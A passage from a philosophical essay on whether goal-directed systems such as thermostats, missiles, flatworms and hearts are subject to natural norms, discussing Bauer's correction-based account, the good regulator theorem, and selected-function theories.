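Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial. But the thermostat doesn't need people to read the dial in order to work. If someone glued the wrong numbers onto it, the thermostat would keep the room at the same temperature, because its mechanism responds to the dial's position, not the numbers. This leaves open whether that position is a representation. Mayr's "program" may be a precedent for representation without a mind. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*,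 suggests that coded information in DNA might represent the form towards which an organism develops.

A more serious difficulty is that representation already involves correctness since, as Garson notes, a representation can *mis*represent something. If a rustling leaf puts the cat's brain into the state that stands for a mouse, the cat has made a mistake. We then have to explain why the state stands for a mouse and not for "a mouse or a rustling leaf", which would make it correct in either case. A common explanation is that the state has the function of indicating mice. But this explanation is circular for anyone who follows Nagel in defining functions by goals and then defines goals by representations.

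Adams and Mele take their account of content from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and they use "information" in a technical sense in which a signal cannot carry false information. A state that both leaves and mice produce therefore does not carry the information that a mouse is present, so something besides information must explain the cat's mistake. According to Barandiaran and Rama, most work that explains meaning by biological norms derives those norms from natural selection, whereas they derive them from an organism's maintenance of itself. On either approach, there must be a norm before a representation can be wrong. Representation may therefore settle what a system's target is, but it is unlikely to be the source of the system's norms.

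### When a regulator can be said to have beliefs

Perhaps an observer can attribute a representation to a system from its behaviour alone. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their theorem did not establish this for every regulator, and researchers have since built many simple artificial agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things.

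In this model, time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. Let *x* be the agent's state and *y* the environment's. At each step, *x* determines the agent's action. The action and *y* determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, and the reading and *x* determine the agent's next state. The agent need not be able to sense everything about its environment.

An observer then chooses a *good set*, *G*, containing every pair (*x*, *y*) that counts as success. For a thermostat, this might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a *good regulator* if there is a set of pairs, *R*, that meets three conditions:

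1. *R* contains at least one pair.
2. Every pair in *R* is also in *G*.
3. If the agent and environment are in *R* at one step, they are still in *R* at the next.

The agent may fail from other starting points, as long as it would succeed forever from those in *R*.

When the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*, and as wanting it to be in one of the states that *G* pairs with *x*:

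beliefs: ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

goals: φ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *G*}

Like a careful reasoner, the agent must update its belief after each action and reading to include every environment state that the old belief and the new evidence leave open. The new belief may also include others, since the agent is allowed to forget. Virgo and colleagues prove that *R* meets the three conditions exactly when the beliefs change in this way, at least one belief includes an environment state, and the beliefs always imply that the agent's goal is met.

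In a toy example, a heat source is one unit to a missile's left (−1), straight ahead (0), one unit to its right (1) or out of view. The missile's internal state is also −1, 0 or 1, and at each step the missile turns by that amount. It then senses the new bearing and stores it as its next state. The source moves across the missile's view only when the missile turns, and a source that leaves its view does not come back. The observer counts any pair of source position and internal state as good if the source is in view.

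If the missile starts in state 1 with the source at 1, it turns right, finds the source straight ahead and keeps it there. If it starts in state 1 with the source at −1, it turns the wrong way and loses the source. The largest suitable *R* therefore contains the pairs whose two numbers differ by at most one. With this *R*, a missile in state 1 believes that the source is either ahead or to the right. But the three pairs in which the numbers match also form a suitable *R*, and if the observer picks that set instead, a missile in state 1 is certain that the source is to the right.

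Virgo and colleagues point out that even a doorstop has beliefs in this sense. It has only one state, so an observer can interpret it as permanently believing that everything is as it should be. They call this model trivial and contrast it with the one they would expect for a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The toy missile falls between the two, because its beliefs depend on its state, which depends on what it senses.

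The observer, rather than the theorem, supplies the agent's goal *G*, which Virgo and colleagues do not expect to be a physical property of the system. It might be a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis. Once the observer has chosen *G*, the dynamics of the agent and environment determine whether any suitable *R* exists. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, so it does not apply directly to an agent that is failing in its actual surroundings. An observer can still imagine an environment in which the agent would succeed, and interpret the agent as believing that it is in that environment. As with the counterfactual analysis, the drawback is that somebody has to choose the environment.

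### The missile and the flare

Suppose a heat-seeking missile is closing in on an aircraft, but the pilot releases a flare and the missile hits that instead. Has it missed an aircraft, or has it reached a heat source? Tugby discusses a homing missile that misses because its target puts out decoys, and is inclined to think that the missile's goal was still to destroy the target.

A theory based on past success would favour the heat source as the target, because missiles of this type have hit both aircraft and flares, and their common feature is heat.

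The counterfactual analysis gives no clear answer, because the missile would have hit either the aircraft or the flare if the other had been absent. Using Woodfield's clause to count the flare as an obstacle assumes that the aircraft is the target. If the target is a heat source, the flare is just another one. Lewis's repair does not help, because the flare leaves the missile's mechanism intact, as the shadows did with the bird. It would help if the pilot had burned out the missile's sensor with a laser.

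On the power account, one can equally describe the missile as having a power to destroy aircraft, which the flare interfered with, or a power to reach hot objects, which it has just exercised perfectly. Both descriptions predict the same flight in every test. Tugby could appeal to the missile's characteristic power, but it is hard to see what in the missile would make the first description right. The explosive charge does not make it right, because it destroys whatever the missile hits.

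A suitable inner representation could settle whether a heat-seeking missile's target is an aircraft or any hot object. In the simplest design, the only relevant signal gives the direction of the strongest heat. Nothing inside the missile responds differently to aircraft and flares, so it is difficult to see how anything inside it could stand for one and not the other. Another missile might store the outline of an aircraft and follow only hot objects that match it. It would ignore an ordinary flare but still follow a burning decoy shaped like an aircraft. Its target is narrower than the first missile's, but the mechanism alone still does not show whether that target is an aircraft or any aircraft-shaped hot object.

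The theorem of Virgo and colleagues permits both interpretations. One observer may choose "the aircraft is in view" as the goal and give the missile a model of the world in which only aircraft are hot. The missile then falsely believes that an aircraft is ahead as it flies at the flare. Another observer may choose "a heat source is in view" and include flares in the model, which makes the missile's belief true. The first observer can keep their interpretation even if the flare falls in a way that no aircraft in their model could, because the theorem places no constraint on an agent's beliefs after a reading that its model rules out.

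If only the missile's present organization and behaviour count, the better answer is that the simple missile has reached its target, a heat source. This agrees with Powers's view that a system controls what it senses, and with Okasha's discussion of the plankton, whose target is a level of light even though they benefit from something else. The missile may still fail to reach a heat source if a fin jams or the flare burns out before it arrives, but it will fail less often than the people who fired it would say. Two factories could build identical missiles, one to destroy aircraft and the other to destroy flares on a practice range, and under the system-property theory both missiles would have to have the same target.

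## Why a norm may require correction

Even if a heat-seeking missile's target is simply a heat source, it does not follow that the missile does something incorrectly when it misses. Bauer connects targets with norms by arguing that a norm exists in nature wherever some arrangement returns a system to a particular state after it has left that state.

Biologists say that livers are malformed, that penguins misidentify their young and that ants miscalculate the way home. They also use such descriptions in explanations, as when they say that an eagle caught a fawn because the fawn hid poorly. Yet it is hard to see how a physical process could be poor or mistaken. The philosopher P. S. Davies thinks this language is a trick that helps the human mind cope with complexity. Bauer replies that biologists also explain behaviour by what animals represent, and representations can be wrong, so if nothing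 in nature were literally incorrect, no deer could misperceive a predator.

### From a judgement to a mechanism

Bauer starts with ordinary human rules. If the rule at Grandma's house is to lock the door, an unlocked door breaks it. "Right" and "wrong" here describe the distance between how things are and how the rule requires them to be. Things are right when that distance is zero and more wrong as it grows.

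The next premise is that these judgements have practical consequences. Judging that the unlocked door breaks the rule gives someone a reason to lock it, other things being equal, while judging that it is as it should be gives no reason to change anything.

Bauer looks for a physical arrangement with consequences similar to those of a judgement, because nature makes no judgements. The arrangement needs a null point, which is a state that things can deviate from. It also needs a process that returns them to that state when they deviate, and this process takes the place of the reason to correct.

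The arrangement must also be local. A man who holds a door open for a woman may be polite in one culture and offensive in another, so whether the act is correct must depend on its surroundings rather than on the act itself. Likewise, in this account, a room at 15°C is too cold if its thermostat is set to 20°C, but an unheated shed at 15°C is neither too cold nor too warm.

### Fences and sheepdogs

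A fence keeps sheep in a field by stopping them from leaving, while a sheepdog lets them wander out and then brings them back. The fence is what Bauer calls a preventative constraint, and the dog is a counteractive one. He compares the two kinds using an abstract system that moves between states at random.

Suppose the system has three states, A, B and C. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to one of the other two. If all three outcomes are equally likely, it spends a third of its time in each state. It may stay in A for a long time, but only by luck.

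Now add a counteractive constraint. From A, the system still has an equal chance of staying, moving to B or moving to C, so it leaves two times in three. But from B or C it always goes straight back to A. Let *a* be the share of time that it spends in A. It will be in A at a given step either because it was there already and stayed, which happens a third of the time, or because it was somewhere else and returned, which always happens:

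*a* = *a*/3 + (1 − *a*)

This gives 5*a*/3 = 1, so *a* = 0.6. The system enters B only from A, on a third of the steps it takes from there, so B's share is 0.6/3 = 0.2, and so is C's. We can check *a* from the average round trip. A visit to A lasts 1.5 steps and the absence that follows lasts one, so the system spends 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 of its time in A.

A purely preventative constraint, by contrast, reduces the chance of leaving A to zero, so the system stays there unless something from outside pushes it into B. The constraint then has no effect on where the system goes. The system's chance of returning to A is one in three, the same as it would be with no constraint.

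| Constraint | Chance of being in A next, starting from A | Chance of being in A next, starting from B or C | Long-run share of time in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Preventative | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Counteractive | 1/3 | 1 | 0.6 |

The preventative constraint, which works like a fence, is better at keeping the system in A. If the system is knocked out of A, it eventually returns by chance and then stays there. But Bauer finds a norm only in the counteractive case, where the constraint works like a sheepdog, because only then does being out of A have consequences that resemble those of being in the wrong. Calling B "unfavoured" in the fence case only identifies which side of the fence it is on, while in the sheepdog case it also explains what happens next and why the system keeps coming back to A although nothing holds it there.

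A system can have a norm of this kind even if it is in the correct state less than half the time. Bauer describes a displaced system as more likely than not to return. If the chance of returning from B or C is 0.6 at each step instead of 1, the equation becomes *a* = *a*/3 + 0.6(1 − *a*), and *a* is about 0.47, so the system violates its norm more often than it meets it. This seems right for a norm, since a speed limit still applies when most drivers exceed it.

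### Body temperature and a flatworm in the light

Sweating corrects overheating rather than preventing it. It begins when the body is too hot and brings the temperature down, as panting does in a dog. A high body temperature is therefore incorrect in Bauer's sense, because the body tends to correct it. He also counts coats as counteracting measures. Putting on a coat because of the cold is a correction, but a coat that someone is already wearing works more like the fence, by slowing the loss of heat.

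According to Bauer, the danger of a high temperature helps to explain why bodies have ways of cooling themselves, but it does not make the temperature incorrect. On this view, a temperature can also be incorrect without being dangerous. At the start of a fever, a person whose temperature is 37°C may shiver until it reaches 39°C, because the body is now regulating itself around a higher value. If correction determines the norm, 37°C is too low for that person at that moment, whether or not the fever is doing any good.

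Bauer makes the same claim about a flatworm out in the open. The worm has light-sensing cells that keep it moving until it is under cover. Being in the open is incorrect because of this response, not because a predator is likely to eat the worm there. A flatworm under a bright laboratory lamp would therefore be in an incorrect state even with no predator nearby, while one lying in the dark beside a predator would not be, as far as this mechanism is concerned. Strictly, the norm should concern light rather than open ground, since the cells would not move the worm out of the open on a dark night.

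Bauer admits that this is counterintuitive, but thinks that people who call the open "bad for" the worm mean only that it lowers the worm's chances of surviving or reproducing, which is a fact about probabilities. For this to be a norm, something in nature would have to work like a judgement in favour of survival, across all living things or at least across each lineage, and he can find nothing of the kind. This reply assumes that a natural norm must resemble an evaluative judgement, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that harm to an organism is already enough to make a state bad.

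In the remaining case, the fawn's bad hiding explained its capture, not a return to any state. Pronghorn fawns hide by lying still on open prairie, and heavy predation keeps this behaviour common through natural selection. Stillness is therefore the stabilized state, and restlessness is a deviation from it. "It hid poorly" means that the fawn was not in the stabilized state. This explains why the eagle caught it, because an eagle would probably have passed over a still fawn.

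This account does explain the capture, but it applies correction to the population instead of the individual fawn. Predation corrects how common restlessness is among pronghorns, but the eagle does not return the restless fawn to stillness. A fawn can therefore be incorrect even if nothing ever corrects it.

### Whether the argument proves that correction is necessary

Bauer offers a model of natural norms but does not claim that it covers all of them, and he says that a case it fails to cover does not falsify it. Biologists may sometimes use normative words where there is no norm, or use them for several different things that no single model could fit. He wants people to judge the model by comparing its merits with those of its rivals. So even if the model is good, it may describe only one way for a system to be under a norm, and other natural norms could involve no correction.

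The premises could still support a stronger conclusion if being incorrect always gave someone a reason for correction. David Papineau gives a counterexample in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999). An elderly man suspects that learning his real chance of developing cancer would upset him, so he avoids the evidence and keeps his cheerful belief that the chance is low. If the belief is false, it is incorrect, but Papineau doubts that the man has any reason to correct it, even one outweighed by his peace of mind. The man doesn't want the truth on this subject, can do nothing about cancer, and breaks no obvious moral rule by remaining hopeful. Similarly, Broome's man without a tie breaks the rule about ties but may have no reason to put one on.

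The step from a reason to a mechanism is also open to doubt. A rule against blocking fire exits gives people a reason to clear them, but the exits may stay blocked for years, and they are incorrectly blocked the whole time. Bauer requires natural norms to have a process that actually returns things to the null point, which is more than human rules seem to supply. He could answer that a rule nobody ever acts on is hardly a rule. This is plausible for table manners but less so for a law the police neglect to enforce.

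The requirement has its strangest results when the correcting mechanism breaks down. In severe heatstroke, a person may stop sweating as their temperature climbs past 40°C. If every means of cooling has failed, nothing can bring the temperature back down, so by Bauer's criterion the temperature is no longer incorrect. He accepts that the flatworm in the open would likewise not be in an incorrect state if something disabled its response to light. The norm thus disappears just when most people would say the system has gone most seriously wrong. The overcorrecting device with *k* = 2.5 also seems to have no norm, because it responds to every error but never gets back to the line.

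### A rule that nothing could break

A separate argument against finding norms in preventative constraints is that it must be possible to violate a norm. *Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein 2016) describes this requirement as close to an axiom among philosophers who study the foundations of ethics, though Douglas Lavin has questioned it. A system that cannot leave A cannot be in the wrong state, so saying that it ought to be in A seems pointless.

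Silverstein raises this problem for Christine Korsgaard, who follows Aristotle in holding that what makes something a member of a kind is also the standard for being a good one. For Aristotle, the capacity to see is what makes something an eye. But then a blind eye isn't an eye at all, so it can't be a bad one. Similarly, Korsgaard defines action as activity by which people make themselves into unified agents. If someone's behaviour fails to do this, they haven't acted at all, so they can't have acted badly. Korsgaard replies that being an action comes in degrees. But Silverstein points out that, on this view, the worse an action is, the less of an action it is, and so the less the standard for actions applies to it.

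The same problem would arise if a system had a target only while it was succeeding. The counteractive constraint avoids this problem because it still applies when the three-state system leaves A, which happens two times in three.

However, the possibility of violation supports only half of Bauer's requirement. It implies that the system must be able to leave the null point, but not that anything must bring it back. A sheep that gets through a gap in the fence has left the field whether or not a dog brings it back, and a slow clock shows the wrong time even if nothing corrects it. People who think the clock is malfunctioning can agree that an unbreakable rule is not a norm and still deny that a norm needs correction.

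The model does not exclude the clock in every case. Bauer wants the constraint to be external, meaning that one could add or remove it without changing the system's possible states. This does not require the system to correct itself. If the clock's owner resets it every evening, the owner is a factor that returns the displayed time to the right time after it has drifted, as the sheepdog returns the sheep. By the two criteria, there is then a norm for the clock. Human manners work this way too, since other people often do the correcting. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that norms need correction, but not that they need *self*-correction, which is what distinguished the torpedo from the clock in 1943.

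### Norms in marbles and mixtures

If a norm requires only an abstract arrangement, many things will have norms. In Bauer's account, a stable balance of predators and prey can be a norm, because deaths tend to restore the balance when there are too many predators. Too large a population of foxes would then be incorrect, and each fox would be wrong only to the extent that it added to the excess. He compares this to burning leaves, which is harmless if one household does it but does a lot of harm if everyone does.

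Non-living systems can also qualify as normative systems. Bauer thinks it would be odd if they could not, because no sharp boundary separates living from non-living things, and because networks of chemicals that help to produce one another exist outside organisms. He then has to explain why physicists and chemists do not talk about correct and incorrect states. He suggests that stability is central to biology, where a main question is how an organism survives from one moment to the next, but not to physics or chemistry. Physicists and chemists therefore have less use for normative words, even where the words would apply.

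This does not fit chemistry well. Equilibrium is one of its central topics, and chemists routinely study how a reaction mixture at equilibrium partly offsets many disturbances, but they do not call the disturbed mixture incorrect. Engineers, however, readily say that a thermostat is holding a room at the wrong temperature. The difference seems to depend more on whether anyone wants a certain outcome than on how much a field studies stability.

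The marble in the bowl is an even harder case for the model. The marble's null point is the bottom of the bowl, and the bowl's shape returns it there after a push. The marble appears to meet both criteria, which would make its position on the side of the bowl incorrect. Bauer could accept this, as Babcock and McShea accept that the marble is minimally goal-directed. Or he could add a condition like Nagel's, that the restoring variable must be able to vary independently of the displacement. This condition would exclude the marble, but it would also mean that returning to a null point is not sufficient for a norm.

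### Likely correction and deserved correction

"A person who breaks a rule is liable to correction" can mean that someone will probably correct them or that correction would be appropriate. A natural mechanism can only make correction probable. The objection is that the argument starts from the idea that correction is appropriate, as it seems to be after a wrong act, but ends with the idea that correction is only likely.

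Bauer grants in a note that human societies often have further standards about who may correct whom, and how. But he thinks that for many ordinary norms, it is enough that correction is likely. If people in a community respond when a stranger stands too close or pronounces a word unusually, and their responses lead the stranger to conform, the community has a norm about distance or pronunciation. An anthropologist can describe the norm without deciding whether the responses were appropriate.

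The threat of a regress is a good reason not to require that corrections be appropriate. If only appropriate correction could create a norm, corrections would need a standard, that standard would need its own appropriate corrections, and so on without end. In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) discusses a similar regress facing the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that norms can be implicit in what people do before anyone states a rule. Brandom has to stop the regress of rules without reducing norms to mere regularities of behaviour. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that he fails, while Salis thinks that a correct understanding of sanctions can rescue the account. Bauer's model also avoids the regress, because it requires only that a correction occur. It does not reduce norms to regularities either, because correction involves more than the regular behaviour that even a slow clock shows.

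The drawback is that the correcting process can never be mistaken about the norm. Papineau raises a similar problem about judgements of colour. A person's disposition to call certain things green does not make those judgements right, because the person may be systematically prone to error. Appealing to the whole community doesn't help, since a community can be prone to error too. Suppose that everyone in a village believes whales are fish and corrects any child who says otherwise. The child has broken the village's norm about what to say, but what the child said is true.

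Bauer can allow for this by distinguishing the village's norm from the truth about whales. That reply is harder to make for a thermostat. If its sensor reads three degrees too low, it will heat the room to 23°C when the dial is set to 20°C, and bring it back to 23°C after every disturbance. The corrections provide only one standard, and by that standard 23°C is the correct temperature. Calling the thermostat faulty requires a different standard, such as the dial setting or its makers' intentions. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) allow for such errors by distinguishing the processes that establish an organism's norms from those by which it follows them. In their computer model, a simple metabolism establishes the norms, and the organism follows them using a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients.

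### Ends and authority

Even if correction gives a flatworm a standard, that standard may still lack authority. *Explaining Practical Normativity* distinguishes a mistake relative to some standard from a mistake without qualification. A person who does something obligatory but impolite makes a mistake only relative to etiquette, whereas failing to do it would be a mistake without qualification. Philosophers dispute whether any standard has this authority, and the subtitle of Howard and Laskowski's *Robust vs Formal Normativity II* (2023) ends "No Authoritative Normativity".

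Silverstein asks whether authority could come from having an aim. Suppose someone throws a crumpled piece of paper at a bin. Given their aim, they succeed if the paper lands in the bin and fail if it lands on the floor. But "success" here just means achieving the aim, so calling the throw a success describes it without implying that there was any reason to make it. Similarly, a cotton knife is a bad knife because it can't cut, but that doesn't give a knife-maker a reason to use steel unless someone needs a knife that cuts. We can also call arsenic a very good poison without recommending it. Silverstein calls such judgements "teleology masquerading as normativity".

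Silverstein points out that the obvious response, that people ought to take the means to their ends, is itself an "ought", so it cannot explain how an "ought" arises from aims alone. Papineau reports a more formal argument from Broome. People say that if John is married, he must have a wife. If they know he is married, they may say "John must have a wife", but they do not mean that he has a wife by necessity. Only the connection between being married and having a wife is necessary. Similarly, it may be true that you ought, if you want your car to go fast, to tune it well. But it doesn't follow from your wanting speed that you ought to tune it, because the "ought" governs the whole conditional.

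Papineau argues that biological ends do not establish what ought to happen either. He remarks that natural selection has arguably designed his knuckles for hitting people, but that it does not follow that he ought to use them that way. He accepts biologists' talk of "biological norms" as long as they do not mean that anything ought to happen. In his view, any "ought" about belief comes from the moral or personal value that people attach to truth.

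The philosopher David Velleman holds that all action aims at understanding what one is doing, and that this aim determines what counts as a reason. Silverstein thinks something like this could work if we add that reasons for action just are the considerations that help practical reasoning achieve its aim. Facts about that aim would then settle what people have reason to do. A critic could still ask why anyone should care about being an agent in Velleman's sense, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "so what" challenge. The proposal would also give no authority to the target of a flatworm or a thermostat, since neither deliberates about what to do.

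Bauer says that a system "ought to be in" its favoured state, but explains this as what is "owing" given the arrangement around it. He can agree with Silverstein, who allows that people may use "normative" broadly enough to cover good knives and working toasters. The flatworm is normative in the weaker sense of being correct or incorrect by a standard, which is the sense that the debate about torpedoes and hearts requires. But this sense also weakens the case for requiring correction. A corrective process seemed necessary because wrongness was thought to give someone a reason to act. If a natural norm gives nobody a reason to do anything, it is less clear why it must produce the effects that having a reason would.

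### Starting with mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, start from the idea that a goal-directed action can be done well or badly, rather than starting from persistence and plasticity and then looking for a norm. Such an action has to be reliable, accurate, timely and effective. They amend Nagel's account of function accordingly, adding that an item's contribution to the system's goal must be "appropriate and timely", and that the system's action must be accurate and effective.

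Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeating sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*. Because the platelets respond to the marker and not to the injury, they can make mistakes. Fatty deposits in an artery can expose the same sequence where there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

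Markers also explain how an action can end at the right time, before its goal is reached. Food may take several hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. A stretched stomach is one of the markers that stop it sooner. This is feedback, but Hill and colleagues do not require feedback about the goal in every case, and they doubt that clotting stops in this way. On their account, an action can therefore be mistaken even if nothing detects or corrects the mistake. They would presumably say that a flatworm with disabled light-sensing cells makes a mistake by staying in the open, but Bauer denies that it does.

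The two accounts differ more clearly on autoimmune disease. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel's theory assigns the wrong goal to an immune system that attacks the body's own cells. Because the immune system uses the same mechanisms against these cells as it would against an infection, the theory seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the immune system cannot tell the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. This conclusion is harder to reach on Bauer's model. If the immune system keeps removing certain healthy cells whenever they appear, their absence looks like the null point, and the cells count as incorrect.

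*Mistakes in action* fits ordinary judgements about failure better than Bauer's account does, but it explains less. Bauer tries to say in purely causal terms what makes a state incorrect. Hill and colleagues use "appropriate" and "timely", which are not causal terms, and something has to determine what the right time is. They mostly appeal to goals that an organism must achieve to survive, and they leave aside the philosophical dispute about whether norms are part of nature. Their definition also can't show that goal-directedness is sufficient for being under a norm, because it includes the norm from the start. To find out whether a torpedo has a standard of its own, we would first have to find out whether its steering is goal-directed in their sense, which depends on whether the torpedo has such a standard.

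Research on zebra finches gives a reason to think that a standard can come before any correction. A young male learns his father's song and then practises thousands of times. Recordings from his brain show that certain dopamine-releasing neurons become more active as his attempts get closer to the song. Bauer's description fits this practice well, with the father's song as the null point and learning as what reduces the distance from it. But as Hill and colleagues point out, a bird that corrects its mistakes must correct them relative to a standard. If a finch memorized the song and then lost the ability to improve, his attempts would still differ from the memorized song. By Bauer's criterion they would no longer be incorrect, though it would be natural to say he was getting the song wrong.

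## Standards that come from design or natural selection

A clock that is five minutes slow shows the wrong time, a blunt knife is a bad knife, and a heart too weak to pump enough blood is a defective heart. None of these can correct itself. If they still fall short of standards that apply to them, then a thing can be subject to a norm without tending to return to a target state, and persistence is not necessary for normativity. Philosophers who argue this way usually look for the standard in the thing's history, either in what someone designed it to do or in what natural selection favoured it for doing.

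### Pens, old cars and adding machines

Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argues that norms can apply to artefacts. Vaesen attributes the opposing view to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, who hold that norms apply only to people because only people can have reasons to act. For Dancy, "a knife ought to be sharp" is a normative claim only if it favours some action, for example by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives.

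Someone who holds that view might say that "the clock ought to show noon" only expresses an expectation. Vaesen replies that we also say a dropped pen "ought" to fall, but if it floated, nobody would call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer. People do complain when a pen releases no ink. Our expectations of an artefact can even conflict with what we think it ought to do. A driver who finds the headlights glowing dimly after hours in a car park expects the car not to start but still thinks it ought to.

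A worn-out old car is a poor means of transport even though its manufacturer did everything anyone could ask, since nobody knows how to build a car that lasts forever. The complaint about the old car is therefore not that its maker ought to have built something better, though that explanation does fit a new car that explodes when the driver turns the key.

Vaesen's own account expresses standards as conditionals. If a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to display 11 when someone enters 7 and 4. We assume that its designer built it to add and that it can, and we judge what it displays against that assumption. Likewise, if something is to count as a clock, it ought to show the right time.

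The pen and the old car show that such judgements are about artefacts and not just about people, but they don't show where the standard comes from. One could write the same conditional for a pebble that makes a poor paperweight, although the pebble has not gone wrong. The obvious difference is that somebody made the clock to tell the time, while nobody made the pebble to do anything. Vaesen values talk of artefact norms because it helps us understand engineering, and is willing to postpone the question of whether those norms are genuinely normative.

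### Hearts that fail

Nobody designed the heart, so its standard must have another source. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, starts from Larry Wright's definition of a function, which covers artefacts and organs alike. The function of *X* is *Z* if:

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

Microwave ovens exist because they heat food, and hearts exist because they pump blood. Hearts also make a beating sound, but the sound did not help hearts spread, so making it is not their function.

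A heart that has never pumped properly is a problem for the definition, because it does not do *Z*. Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this problem by requiring only the right kind of history. A heart's selected function is to pump blood because earlier hearts, by pumping, helped their owners reproduce. The present heart can have this function even if it does not pump, or if its pumping does not help anyone reproduce, as in a mule, which is sterile. Burelli makes the same point about a microwave oven, which is still for heating food even if it has always been broken or someone uses it as a sock drawer.

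A part's history therefore determines whether it is malfunctioning or has no function. If an accident blinds an animal, its eyes still have the function of seeing but fail to perform it. If a species has lived in dark caves for many generations, its residual eyes may no longer have that function, in which case their blindness is not a defect. Tugby reports an objection that such theories let a trait keep an ancestral function it no longer performs, with the whale's pelvis and the eyes of fish that live in darkness as possible examples. It is unclear how soon a function lapses, so a defender has to say how recent the selection must be.

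The philosopher Karen Neander wrote that to give something a natural function is to give it a standard "that it could fail to meet, even chronically". Definitions that identify a goal from a system's own record of success are hard to apply to a kitten that has never caught anything. When the standard comes from natural selection, it depends on the successes of the kitten's ancestors, so it still applies to a kitten that fails every time.

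The resulting standard does not depend on what is good for the animal. A polar bear's fur has the function of retaining heat even if the bear dies of heatstroke at the equator. The standard does not depend on morality either, since a murderer's heart is a good heart if it pumps well. Most importantly, it does not depend on correction. A weak heart falls short of what hearts were selected for even if nothing restores its strength, or even tends to.

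### Whether a function is a norm

Sceptics reply that a history of success explains why hearts exist but does not make it wrong for a heart to fail. Davies, who criticises normative language in biology, holds a view of this kind. The subtitle of Davies (2000), *The Nature of Natural Norms*, is "Why Selected Functions are Systemic Capacity Functions". A part's systemic capacity function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, the contractile vacuole of a single-celled organism helps to remove excess water. If selected functions are only a variety of these, then once we have said that a weak heart contributes less to circulation than the hearts that selection favoured, we add nothing to the description by saying that it should pump harder.

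Bauer takes the less sweeping position that functions may be real even if a theory can explain them without supplying literal norms. The "norm" that a heart should pump would then be only a useful way of thinking. Norms can also exist without functions. An isolated community may come to pronounce a word in a certain way because learners copy expert speakers, and the pronunciation may serve no purpose until outsiders arrive and it begins to mark who belongs. Bauer therefore treats whether a given function comes with a norm as a separate empirical question, and the answer depends on whether something corrects departures from it.

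This defends the claim that correction is necessary largely by assuming it. If a norm is just a standard of correctness, a selected function seems to supply one, because it separates the performances hearts were selected for from all others. Bauer asks for more because he models natural norms on judgements that give people reasons to act, but the doubts about the man without a tie and the hopeful old man also apply to that comparison.

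Performances are easy to divide into two groups. Hearts, for example, could also be sorted into loud and quiet ones. Millikan's followers can answer that pumping, unlike loudness, explains why hearts exist. This is a good reason to single out pumping, but Davies can accept the explanation and still ask what makes pumping the correct performance.

### Rules of design and the signals that enforce them

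Harms (1999), in *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, agrees with the sceptics that what natural selection favoured is not in itself a norm, so nobody is obliged to use a trait as evolution "designed" it. But Harms thinks natural selection does create rules with two features that philosophers had failed to find elsewhere in nature. The rules can be broken, unlike laws of nature, and they do not depend on what a culture decrees the way customs do.

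A rule of adapted design, in this sense, is a set of pairs:

*R* = {⟨condition, process⟩ : natural selection favoured the trait for performing the process in the condition}

For the pupil of the eye, the set would include ⟨bright light, narrowing⟩ and ⟨dim light, widening⟩. The rule fails when a condition occurs without its process, such as when a pupil stays wide in bright light.

Some of these rules give signals their meaning. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different warning cries for leopards, eagles and pythons, and they run up the nearest tree when they hear the leopard cry. According to Harms, that cry is true in the circumstances where climbing a tree in response has benefited vervets, namely when a leopard is close enough to be dangerous. A separate rule for producing the cry pairs it with the sights and sounds that sentries evolved to react to. If rustling grass is one of these, and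 a sentry cries when only the wind is moving the grass, it has reacted just as its ancestors did, but the cry is false. The cry would be false even if no vervet ever discovered the mistake, so misrepresentation on this account does not require correction either.

For Harms, a false cry violates a norm only if there is a normative system, in a narrower sense than the one used so far. Such a system is a signalling system that evolved to regulate another system, and its corrective signals mean that some rule of that other system has failed. The main example comes from the biologist Robert Trivers, who suggested in 1971 how human cooperation might have evolved. Emotions that lead people to help one another also leave them open to cheats, who accept help and give none. Trivers proposed that indignation evolved as a defence. It stops the helper from giving more, frightens the cheat into behaving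 better, and in extreme cases leads people to injure, exile or kill the cheat.

Suppose Ann shared meat with Ben last week, and today she has none while he has plenty. Suppose also that the rule for cooperation contains the pair ⟨someone who helped you needs help that you can give, you give it⟩. The table shows when Ann's indignation would be true.

| Did Ann help Ben earlier, and can he now help her? | Does Ben share? | Rule of cooperation | Ann's indignation, if she feels it |
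|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | False |
| Yes | No | Broken | True |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | False |
| No | No | Satisfied | False |

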